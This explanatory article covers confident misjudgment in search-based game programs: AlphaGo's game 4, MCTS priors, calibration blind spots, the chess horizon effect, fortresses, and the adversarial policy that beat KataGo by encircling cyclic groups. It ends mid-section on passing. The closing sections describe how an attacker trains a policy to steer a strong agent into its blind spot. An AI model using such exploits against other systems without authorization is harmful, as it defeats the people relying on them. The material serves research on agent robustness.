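# Confident misjudgment in search-based agents and how it is detected

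## What is confident misjudgment in an agent that searches?

An agent that searches generates possible futures, scores where each one leads, and takes the action whose futures score best. Chess and Go programs work this way, and so do some robots and software planners. Confident misjudgment occurs when the score is close to certain but wrong. For example, a program might estimate a 99% chance of winning from a lost position. The agent has only the score to act on, so it plays as if it were ahead and doesn't try to save the game.

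The best-known early example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won the first three. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that the program held a strong position for the first half of game 4. Lee then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. The output of its value network, the part that predicts the winner, did not fall immediately. Hassabis said it "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

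Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commented on the match, concluded that move 78 did not actually work against correct play, as Garlock (2016) reported the next day in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo's optimism before move 79 was sound, and the misjudgment covers only the eight plies (single moves by one player) from 79 to 87. Game 4 is also a mild example because 70% is short of certainty. The Go programs that later lost to cyclic groups, which are closed rings of stones, were far more confident.

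In the 2020 *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said that the team had known about such errors before the match and called them delusions. In about one game in five, AlphaGo would misunderstand some part of the position for tens of moves. Silver predicted a 4–1 result based on that rate.

Early in game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones, and the team was convinced that another delusion had begun. Fan, in *Challenge Match*, a commentary that draws on the program's data, found that the win rate had barely changed at that moment. It passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won. Silver concluded that designers should trust a system once it judges better than they do. The two games seem to support a weaker conclusion, that a steady, favourable estimate after an apparent blunder can be wrong,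 as in game 4, or right, as in game 5, and that the team could not tell which from the number alone. beSUCCESS quoted the team after game 4 as saying that weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone".

### Looking ahead and stopping

In a game tree, the current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again until the game ends. With b legal moves per position and a length of d plies, the tree holds about b^d sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

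If a computer could search the whole game tree, it would not need to judge positions. It would mark each finished game as won or lost and work backwards. Each position would take the value of the continuation that is best for the agent when the agent is to move, and worst for the agent when the opponent is to move. This procedure, called minimax, gives the true value of a position under perfect play.

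Real programs have to stop searching early, so they cut the tree off after some number of plies and replace everything below the cut with an estimate from an evaluation function. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, contrasts two chess positions to show how much the evaluation function matters. In one, a bishop sacrifice leads within a few moves to checkmate or a win of material, so almost any evaluation function will score the resulting positions correctly. In the other, a pawn advance brings a lasting advantage in space but nothing more tangible, so the accuracy of the program's assessment depends on how well its evaluation function values space.

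Klein also describes a case where that feel was missing. In a 2008 game against grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, the chess program Rybka had more material in a completely blocked position. Its evaluation underestimated the weakness of its pawn structure, so it made a bad move instead of drawing by repetition, and it lost.

A depth-limited search can go wrong because the evaluation function scores a position inaccurately, or because the decisive event lies just past the depth limit, which is the horizon effect. Minimax cannot correct either error, since it passes the estimates up the tree as if they were actual results.

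### Two networks in place of rules

Chess programmers could write usable evaluation functions by hand, but nobody wrote a good enough one for Go. AlphaGo replaced the handwritten rules with two neural networks.

One is the policy network, which takes a position and assigns each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it picked the human's move 57% of the time. The probability it gives a move before any search is that move's prior, and the search starts with the moves that have the highest priors.

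The other is the value network, which takes a position and returns a single number, the predicted result. To train it, Silver and colleagues first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then had the improved network play both sides of 30 million new games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who won. They used only one position per game because the network memorised results when they trained it on every position of complete human games. Its mean squared error was then 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games it had not seen. With one position per self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

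Google wrote that Lee's move 78 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played", and DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats the figure. Neither page describes it as the prior in AlphaGo's search, but a network that predicts human moves is the obvious source of such a number, so the prior was probably of that order.

### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo does not search every branch to a fixed depth. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree one position at a time and puts most of its effort where the moves look good. One cycle, or simulation, goes like this:

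1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program picks a move at each position by a fixed rule, given below, until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
2. Expansion. It adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves available there.
3. Evaluation. The value network scores the new position. AlphaGo also played a quick game from there to the end with a much weaker policy, and averaged the outcome with the network's score.
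4. Backup. The program carries the result back up the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value now includes the new result.

After thousands of simulations, the program plays the most-visited move at the root. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average evaluation because a few outlying evaluations affect visit counts less than averages.

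The selection rule is called PUCT. For each move it computes

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the move so far for the player making it, P its prior, n its own visits, N the visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant that sets how much the search explores. The program selects the move with the highest score. At first the second term dominates and the search follows the priors. As n grows that term shrinks and the average takes over.

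A small invented game tree shows how this affects a rare refutation. The agent can play A or B. After A, the opponent has an ordinary reply, X, and a very strong one, Y. Playing B changes little. The values are the value network's estimates of the agent's winning chances.

| Position | Prior of the move leading to it | Value for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| After B | 0.20 | 0.55 |
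| After A, then X | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| After A, then Y | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A two-ply minimax search is enough to show that the opponent would answer A with Y, so A is worth 0.10 and the agent should play B.

Suppose MCTS now runs with c = 1, and a reply with no visits starts from the same average as the position it belongs to. After 108 simulations, A has 100 visits and B has 8. At the root, A scores 0.72 + 0.80 × √108 / 101 = 0.802 and B scores 0.55 + 0.20 × √108 / 9 = 0.781, so the search goes down A again. The opponent moves next, so the agent's value of 0.72 becomes 0.28 for the opponent. Reply X, with 99 visits, scores 0.28 + 0.99 × √99 / 100 = 0.3785. Reply Y, with no visits, scores 0.28 + 0.01 × √99 / 1 = 0.3795. Y's score is slightly higher, so the search tries Y for the first time.

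The value network's first evaluation of Y is 0.10, which reflects the danger. But backup averages this with A's 100 earlier evaluations of 0.72, so A's value only falls from 0.720 to 0.714. The search then picks Y every time it reaches this branch, since Y is plainly the opponent's better reply, but A's average drops below B's only after 38 visits to Y. The agent plays the move with the most visits, and B doesn't overtake A in visits until roughly 320 simulations in total. An agent that had to move at simulation 108 would have played A and reported a 72% chance of winning.

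If Y's prior had been 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the program would have first tried Y after about 10,000 visits to that position instead of about 100. The wait also depends on the starting value given to untried replies. If the program had scored them as losses for the player making them, it would have first tried Y after about 970 visits, even with a prior of 1 in 100. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge on the true values, a result that Silver and colleagues cite for the standard form of MCTS, but a program with limited time can run only a limited number of simulations.

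### What the percentage measures

A value network's "70%" is closer to a forecast about a particular set of games than a statement of how sure the program is. Silver and colleagues define the network's target as the expected outcome from a position when a given policy p chooses the moves for both players. They used the self-play network as p, then used the result to approximate the value under perfect play, which is what a player would like to know. This involves two approximations, and each can fail without the other. The network may misestimate the expected outcome under p, or that outcome may differ from the value under perfect play.

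The network can fail to match the self-play results. Because it has adjustable weights rather than a table of all positions, it has to extrapolate when it evaluates a kind of position that hardly ever arose in self-play. The low test error of 0.234 doesn't rule out such failures. The test and training positions came from different games, but the same self-play network played all of them, so a kind of position that is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set.

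The self-play results themselves can also be misleading. Suppose one side has a winning sequence that the self-play network finds in 50 games out of 1,000, and the other side wins the remaining 950. The correct prediction for self-play is then that the other side wins 95% of the time, even though it would lose every game to an opponent who knows the sequence. More data of the same kind would only confirm the 95%.

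Neither failure shows in the output. The value network returns one number, and 0.70 looks the same whether it is based on a hundred thousand similar positions or on none. Search adds some information by checking the first estimate against later positions, but the same network scores those positions. If a whole family of positions shares the error (a blind spot), averaging over more of them does not remove it.

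In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Silver argued that self-play should correct confident misjudgment in time. When a program expects to win and then loses, the loss exposes an error that the next round of training can correct. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. Silver agreed that fixing one error opens others, but said that in two-player games the process still leads to perfect play if the program could represent every position separately, as in a big table. No program can do this for Go, which has about 10^170 positions by Silver's count. The argument also assumes that the misjudgment leads to a loss. When both sides share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so training gets no signal to correct it. The 100–0 score is good evidence of AlphaGo Zero's strength against the earlier program, but much weaker evidence of how well it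 judges positions that neither program would steer towards.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on a class

The usual check on a forecaster is calibration, which means that the agent should win about 70% of the positions it rates at 70%. A second measure, log loss, scores each forecast separately as −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. A 95% forecast of a win has a log loss of 0.05 if the agent wins and 3.0 if it loses. If the agent loses after a 99.99% forecast, the log loss is 9.2, and after a 100% forecast it is infinite. AlphaGo's training used squared error, which penalizes wrong forecasts near 100% less severely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the squared error is 0.90 for a wrong 95% forecast and 1 for a wrong 100% forecast.

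Both measures are normally averages over many positions, so they can hide large errors on a rare class of positions. For example, an agent that rates one million positions at 95% and wins 950,000 of them is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But 100 of those positions could belong to a class in which the agent always loses. For that class, the forecast is 95% and the actual win rate is 0%. The win rate on the other 999,900 positions is 95.01%, almost the same as the forecast.

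These errors barely affect log loss either. Over the whole million, it averages 0.1985. If someone repaired the agent so that it gave those 100 positions a 5% chance and changed nothing else, the average would fall to 0.1982. Because the repair barely lowers the average, a training process that minimises it may well use its capacity elsewhere. Detecting the problem requires computing the loss on the class by itself, where it is 3.0, and that requires knowing that the class exists.

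This might not matter much in ordinary play, where it affects one position in ten thousand. But calibration averages assume that positions turn up at their usual rate, and an opponent can influence which positions turn up. An opponent who has learned to steer the game into the special class can do so every time, and the agent will then lose nearly every game even though its calibration figures do not change.

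### Missing a plan and misscoring it

The invented tree can go wrong in two ways, which need different repairs. In the tree as it stands, the value network would have scored Y correctly, but the search had not yet tried it. This is a search failure, in which the search never tries a good plan (here the opponent's) that the evaluation would have preferred. More simulations, or a better prior for Y, would fix it.

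If we change one entry in the table so that the network also gives 0.72 to the position after Y, the search can visit Y a thousand times and A will stay at 0.72, as long as the positions beyond Y get the same score. This is a scoring failure, in which the evaluation ranks a bad plan that the search tried at least as high as a good one.

Game 4 may involve both kinds of failure. If the prior for move 78 was near 1 in 10,000, AlphaGo's search would have explored it very little while choosing move 77. After Lee played it, that prior no longer mattered because the search started from a position that already included the move, yet the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%. The delay until move 87 therefore looks more like a scoring failure, although low priors on Lee's later moves could have contributed. Redmond went over the key points with the DeepMind team that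 evening and again at breakfast, and Garlock wrote that they were still trying to understand what had caused the mistake.

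## How does a search limit hide a coming loss?

A depth limit is most harmful when the program can change the timing of events. If a move delays a loss by two plies, the loss can fall beyond the last ply searched, and the program then scores the move as if it had prevented the loss.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this problem the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. He described two forms. In the negative form, the program plays delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond the search limit. In the positive form, it takes something early that it could have had later on better terms, because the search doesn't reach the better outcome. Other programmers had reported the negative form but had largely overlooked the positive one.

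### One trapped bishop, ply by ply

*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells an example of Berliner's in modern notation. White's bishop is on a4, at the edge of the board, and Black's pawns on b5 and c5 are about to win it. If the bishop retreats to b3, the c-pawn advances to c4 and traps it. White can get a pawn for the bishop but can't save it.

Suppose the program searches three plies and then plays out any worthwhile captures before it scores the position. It counts a pawn as 1, a bishop or knight as 3 and a rook as 5. The table uses these values to show White's gain or loss at each depth in two lines. "Bb3" means bishop to b3, a square on its own means a pawn move, and "x" marks a capture.

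| Plies | Line | Score where the line stops | Score after captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.Bb3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.Bb3 c4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 c4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 c4 3.Bxc4 | 0 | −3 |

The retreat looks safe for two plies but loses two points at the third. The program therefore tries other first moves, including 1.e5, a pawn push that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. If Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3 and the search reaches its three-ply limit. Beyond that limit the program examines only captures, so it never tries Black's next move, c4, which captures nothing. The program reports a loss of one point and plays 1.e5. Only a five-ply search would show that this line loses a point more than retreating at once.

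After 1.e5 dxe5 the bishop is still in danger, and the next search again covers only three plies. The program now gives up a rook for a bishop (2.Rxd7 Nxd7) and then retreats. The search counts this trade as a two-point loss, the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, so a program that values bishops even slightly above 3 will choose it. Black then plays c4 anyway, and White ends up five points down instead of two. Berliner had seen programs continue this way for five or six moves, turning a clearly better position into a hopeless one.

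An opponent who knows about the horizon effect can provoke it, as Friedel did in 1983 against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer. Friedel, playing White, could take a knight in the corner immediately, but Black's pawns would then win the game. He moved his king away instead. When the computer searched the winning pawn plan, it found that White could now respond by taking the knight. It gave up two pawns to postpone that capture, and the game ended in a draw.

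In the positive form, the program pursues a gain within its search limit instead of hiding a loss. In one of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn two steps from promotion. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, and a three-ply search detects that gain. But White must then force checkmate with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. White could instead make two bishop moves that Black cannot prevent and then promote the pawn to a queen. The promotion lies beyond the three-ply limit, so the program settles for the knight. In another example, a program exchanges pawns and rooks only because its knight then reaches a strong central square on the last ply searched, but a pawn drives the knight away on the next move.

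### What more depth costs

Searching deeper may achieve little, as a position in Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) shows. White's bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns in turn, and the bishop takes each one, which uses up eight plies. A search that stops there can score the position as a loss of four pawns, with the queen safe.

Each additional delaying move of this kind requires searching two plies deeper. Most chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the minimax result. Even with the best possible move ordering, a search of D plies with W moves per position must score at least W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 final positions. With 35 moves per position, that is about 3 million at eight plies and 105 million at ten, so getting past one more delaying move takes 35 times the work. The Chessprogramming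 wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes the programmer Amir Ban, who argued in 1998 that exposure to horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching deeper in general was a poor way to limit the damage.

### A correct move for the wrong reason

The horizon effect can also produce a good move by accident. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) recalls giving Leonid Kubbel's 1922 chess study to one of the best table-top computers of 1983. Black is about to promote a pawn, and White can win only by giving away a knight with 1.Nc6, which leads to checkmate on the eleventh ply. The computer alternated between other moves for about an hour and a half, then switched to 1.Nc6. Friedel was impressed because computers of the time could not search eleven plies ahead.

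One of Friedel's readers, Timm Deeg, then moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer had not found the mate. The checkmate depends on White's king being close by, so a program that had calculated it should stop choosing the sacrifice once the king is elsewhere. The computer chose the sacrifice because Black has to use a move to take the knight, which pushed the promotion beyond the last ply searched. When Friedel let the machine run overnight, it went back to 1.Kb5, which loses, so in this case deeper search made the decision worse.

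Solving a test position is weak evidence that the program's evaluation behind the move is right. Deeg's method provides stronger evidence by changing the position so that the good reason for the move disappears, then checking whether the program still plays it.

### Extending the lines that matter

Because searching every line deeper takes so much computation, programmers extend only selected lines. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program used an early version of this method, searching each new best line two plies deeper. That is enough to expose the pawn push in the table, but it fails when the threat takes two or more moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon alone could not solve the problem.

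Quiescence search, which the trapped-bishop example already included, continues from the last ply of the main search with captures only, or with captures and a few checks, until the position is quiet. Either side may stop capturing when a further exchange would hurt it. In the table, this changes a misleading +1 to −2. Quiescence search adds a small search below every final position, so programmers allow only a few kinds of move. As a result, it does not try quiet moves such as c4, and Marsland adds that it copes badly with forks, where one piece attacks two others, and with threats of checkmate.

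Checks can also use up plies, because a player in check must respond. A program that is about to lose its queen can keep giving check until the search runs out of depth, and it then scores the position as if the queen were saved. *Re: What is horizon effect?* (Hyatt, 2006) explains that programs therefore use check extensions, which search one ply deeper whenever a move gives check. Recapture extensions similarly add depth during exchanges, where a capture and the forced reply would otherwise use up two plies.

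In his UC Irvine lecture notes *Which nodes to search?* (1997), David Eppstein warns that too many extensions can make the search tree enormous or even infinite. His remedy is to count each level of depth as 24 units and always extend by less than 24, so that every move uses up some depth. Check and recapture extensions still don't address quiet delaying moves, such as the four blocking pawns.

Singular extensions are more general. If one move is much better than all the others, the program searches it further, whether or not it is a check or a capture. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu described the idea in 1988, and Deep Blue or its predecessors used it. It suits long forced sequences, but the program first has to search the alternatives well enough to establish that they are worse. The extension also does not apply when the defender has several equally good ways to stall. Black has that choice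 in Marsland's position, where several pawns can block the bishop.

By 2006, Hyatt judged that the effect was still present but far less obvious than in the 1970s, when programs searched four or five plies.

### Long forced lines in Go

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but it can run only a limited number of simulations, so it can still miss a loss at the end of a long enough forced line. The standard example in Go is the ladder, one of the first tactics a beginner learns.

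In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. At each turn the fleeing player has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one move that keeps up the threat. The sequence hardly branches, but it can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome depends on what is at the far end. The attacker captures the fleeing stones if they reach the edge or enemy stones, but if they reach a friendly stone, they escape and the attacker's position usually collapses.

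A person can read a ladder by following its diagonal across the board. MCTS adds one position per simulation, so it needs at least 60 simulations along that one line to reach the result of a 60-ply ladder. Until then, the search averages the network's guesses about half-finished ladders. If those guesses are wrong, the true result is at first only one of about sixty values in the average. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that many kinds of Go programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move, though less often than with few.

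Their account draws largely on discussion with David Wu, the creator of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo no longer has the problem because a separate, hand-coded module works out ladders and passes the answer to the network as an input.

KataGo also has hand-made repairs for two other weaknesses. The first is for misjudged liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group with no liberties left comes off the board. Programs occasionally failed to detect that one side could capture a very large group on its next move, in positions an intermediate human player would judge correctly. The capture was only a ply or two away, so search depth can hardly have been the cause. KataGo now receives liberty counts as inputs, which reduces the problem. The second repair is for some extremely complicated openings, especially the Flying Dagger, where a player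 must find unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. KataGo's training included a large collection of variations for these openings.

Someone had to know about each weakness before it could be repaired. Wang and colleagues make this point about the ladder module. They also discovered that KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, a weakness that none of these repairs prevented.

Another position, built by hand, has a simple win for Black. Black's stones form several separate groups. If White plays between two of them, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any pair. Once all the groups are connected, Black can capture a large white group and win. But when KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the games.

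Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo struggles because it must follow the rule flawlessly for a long time, and a single missed reply loses the game. Even a small error rate would then lead to many losses. If Black had to find 20 correct replies in a row and found each with probability 97.5%, it would win only about 60% of games (0.975^20). A human applies the same rule each time, whereas KataGo has to find the right move afresh at each turn. The 40% is the share of games lost, not the program's stated confidence, and the position looks unlike real play, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in long plans than of confident misjudgment.

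### Positions where nothing ever happens

In the trapped-bishop example and in ladders, a deep enough search would reach the decisive event. A chess fortress has no such event, because the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. The game is a draw, but the stronger side is still far ahead in material at the end of line after line. An evaluation function that rewards material will therefore score the position as a win at ply 50 as well as at ply 10.

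The rules eventually let a player claim a draw in such a game, once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. That is 100 plies, but the stronger side can restart the count by moving a pawn or giving up a piece, so a search may have to go much deeper than 100 plies to reach the draw.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game between Stockfish, the leading chess engine, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses MCTS and a large neural network. Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew the game. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish put its own advantage at +7, and its score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves.

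Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to their largest network, without any search. It gave a draw a 76% chance and put 93% of its move probability on the only move that holds the draw. The network had probably learned to recognize a blockade, which Stockfish's extensive search did not enable it to do. But Monroe and Chalmers chose this game to show their networks' strengths, and one game doesn't establish how often a network would judge fortresses more accurately than a search.

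The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a more extreme example. White has a king and four pawns against Black's queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The queen and rooks are stuck behind a locked wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Most human players can see this from the structure, without calculating any particular line.

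Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, on variations of the position. It recognised the draw with one black bishop but not with two. When three extra pawns replaced the second bishop, keeping Black's material advantage the same, Stockfish recognised the draw again, but it failed to do so when a fourth pawn was added. None of these changes affects the blockade. The pattern suggests that the material count eventually outweighs whatever else the engine has found.

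### A team of diverse chess agents

Zahavy and colleagues wanted to know whether a group of differently trained agents would solve positions that a single agent fails to solve. They started from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by self-play, and trained ten players within one network. An extra input specifies which player the network acts as.

Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also received a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from their most similar teammate. This reward is proportional to 1 − (d/ℓ)³, where d is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and ℓ is a target distance. It pushes players apart when they are closer than the target distance, is zero at the target, and pulls them together when they are farther apart, so that they do not play badly just to be different.

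Each player runs its own search on a puzzle, and a rule then picks one player. Among the players whose evaluations are close to the highest, the main rule picks the one with the lowest evaluation, to guard against overestimates. The researchers also recorded whether any player had the right answer, which gives an upper limit on how well any such rule could perform.

The Penrose set holds 53 positions, including fortresses, other blocked positions and variations on two Penrose puzzles. A program passes if its evaluation after searching is close enough to the true result. Hard Talkchess is a set of 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts collected because engines found them difficult. AlphaZero and the team used 100 million simulations per position, and the other engines had 20 minutes per move.

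| Program | Penrose set | Hard Talkchess |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% | 73.9% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% | 87.6% |
| Crystal (Stockfish with fortress detection) | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% | 66.0% |
| Team: player 0 alone | 50.3% | 68.4% |
| Team: player picked by the rule | 49.7% | 77.6% |
| Team: any player correct | 54.7% | 84.2% |

Diversity helped on Hard Talkchess, where the rule gained nine percentage points over player 0. In matches against AlphaZero, choosing the best player for each opening gained about 50 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with 30 for player 0 alone. On the Penrose set, the rule gained nothing. All ten players failed on almost half of the positions in that set, so they seem to share much of the same blind spot. These figures come from a single training run of the team.

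The scores on the Penrose set are worse than they look. According to Zahavy and colleagues' printed solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws. A program that called every position a draw would score 87%, far above anything in the table. Stockfish 15 failed on about 23 positions, and only seven positions in the set are not draws, so it must have misjudged at least 16 drawn positions as favouring one side.

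More search time helped some engines. Going from 2 minutes to 20 raised Stockfish 15's score from 42.3% to 56.6%, but Stockfish 8's only from 30.4% to 32.2%. Crystal, which has code for recognising fortresses, already scored 54.5% after 2 minutes. Like KataGo's ladder module, that code gives the engine information it would find slowly or not at all by searching.

Zahavy and colleagues then tested whether AlphaZero was incapable of judging these positions or had just not encountered them in training. The AlphaZero they trained in a smaller set-up passed only 3.6% of the Penrose set. On the original Penrose position, which is a draw, its network predicted a win for White, and a search of a million simulations changed this to a loss. A version that began half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without being given the solutions, passed 96%. When they also varied how close the starting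 positions were to the 50-move limit, it passed all 53.

So the network could learn the right values once its training included such positions, but it is less clear how far that learning carries over. In one test, the researchers trained the agent on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17. It passed 88%, about what it would score by always answering "draw", so the result doesn't show that it learned anything subtler than "blocked positions are draws". In a second test, they held back the original Penrose position and all its variations. The agent passed 2 of these 17, although 15 were draws and so were most of its training positions, so even that simple rule did not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of blockade.

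More recent engines have improved, but by an unknown amount. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, its "correction history" adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search. The developers write that this and other refinements make the engine significantly better at evaluating fortresses, but they give no solve rate. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor, but its release notes do not mention fortresses.

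Long thinking times alone do not identify this kind of problem. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents computer-generated positions in which Stockfish often needs significant time to find the best line, probably because the many pieces create a large search tree, but it does eventually find it. An Elo gain is also weak evidence that an engine handles fortresses better, because the engine can earn it in ordinary games, where a fortress seldom decides the result.

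## Why were superhuman Go programs certain of games they had lost?

Go programs had a weakness that, like chess engines' trouble with fortresses, seldom showed in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues found it by training an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail rather than to play well in general. Their policy steered games against KataGo into this weakness. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but it lost 973 of 1,000 games to the policy at that setting.

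The attacker's wins over KataGo can't come from general strength, because it plays badly. *Human games*, a page on the research team's website, records Tony Wang, a novice, beating it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beating an earlier attacker by more than 250. When the team let the public play against it on an online Go server, it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games.

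### Liberties, eyes and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty (an empty point adjacent to the group).

A group becomes permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties while the other stayed open. A group without two eyes may still escape by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, it is dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board because capturing them would waste moves.

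A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones around some of the opponent's stones. The ring may have no eyes, even though it tends to look strong because the stones inside it look dead. If it has none and the opponent also surrounds it from the outside, it cannot connect to other friendly stones, and its survival can depend on a race in which each side fills the other's liberties.

### One lost game

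Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study and an expert amateur player, analysed a typical game. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker's first moves were poor, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Pelrine agreed, saying that a strong human would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the attacker began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped the attacker later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could ignore moves there. From move 74 the attacker used the stones in its square group as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a loop around the group, and the attacker's stones gradually surrounded the loop.

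KataGo had its last chance to save the group at move 189. One simple move would have done so, and KataGo would still have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the group. KataGo lost 109 moves later by 83.5 points, according to *Game analysis*, another page on the team's website.

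KataGo was winning under perfect play until move 189, so a high estimate of its chance of winning was correct up to that point. The estimate was still a bad forecast of this game, because KataGo was about to fall into a trap it could have avoided. After move 189, the estimate was wrong even assuming perfect play.

It might still have been roughly right as a forecast of self-play, since a copy of KataGo playing the attacker's side might have missed the chance to capture the ring. One could test this by letting KataGo play both sides from the position after move 189 and counting how often White captures the ring.

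### Certain until the capture

In the other games it lost, KataGo also typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also measured the log loss of KataGo's predictions at each stage of the game, with 4,096 visits per move. Log loss rises when confident predictions turn out wrong. In the games that the attacker won, it stayed above its usual self-play level for most of the game and approached that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. By then, the attacker had often captured the ring. KataGo did not resign in these games, so play could continue long after the result was clear.

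Looking only at lost games can explain little of KataGo's apparent overconfidence. It would make any forecaster seem overconfident, since even a calibrated one loses 1% of the games it rates at 99%. But KataGo lost 97.3% of all its games against this opponent, so a forecaster calibrated for these games would have given it about a 3% chance of winning on average.

In some games the estimate swung back and forth before the capture. *Game analysis* gives the figures for one of them, in which KataGo played white with 4,096 visits per move:

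| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The attacker captured the ring at move 273. The swings came during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone at the same spot and must play elsewhere before recapturing. The player who would win under perfect play changes only when someone makes a mistake. If all six estimates were right, KataGo gave up a winning position three times in 24 moves and the attacker did so twice. That is possible, because the attacker does miss captures, but it seems more likely that KataGo's search kept evaluating the same fight differently. The attacker's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

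Pelrine also looked at ten games that KataGo won. In each, the attacker had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. These wins are weak evidence that KataGo ever judged the ring correctly. It may have detected the danger in those six games, but its moves were also ordinary ones for finishing a game when far ahead.

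Results against an older, weaker KataGo network give some reason for doubt. Partway through training, the attacker relied on a cruder trick of luring its opponent into building a large group with few liberties. This worked less and less well against the older network, even as it worked better against newer ones. Pelrine attributes the difference to the many unnecessary defensive moves the older network made when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group. The stronger networks left the group alone and took points elsewhere, which is efficient if the group is safe.

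### Losing by passing

Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained a simpler attacker that beat KataGo by getting it to stop playing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs usually play under Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip the discussion. Stones still on the board count as alive, and an empty region belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. (The version in these experiments first removed stones from inside groups that were provably safe.)

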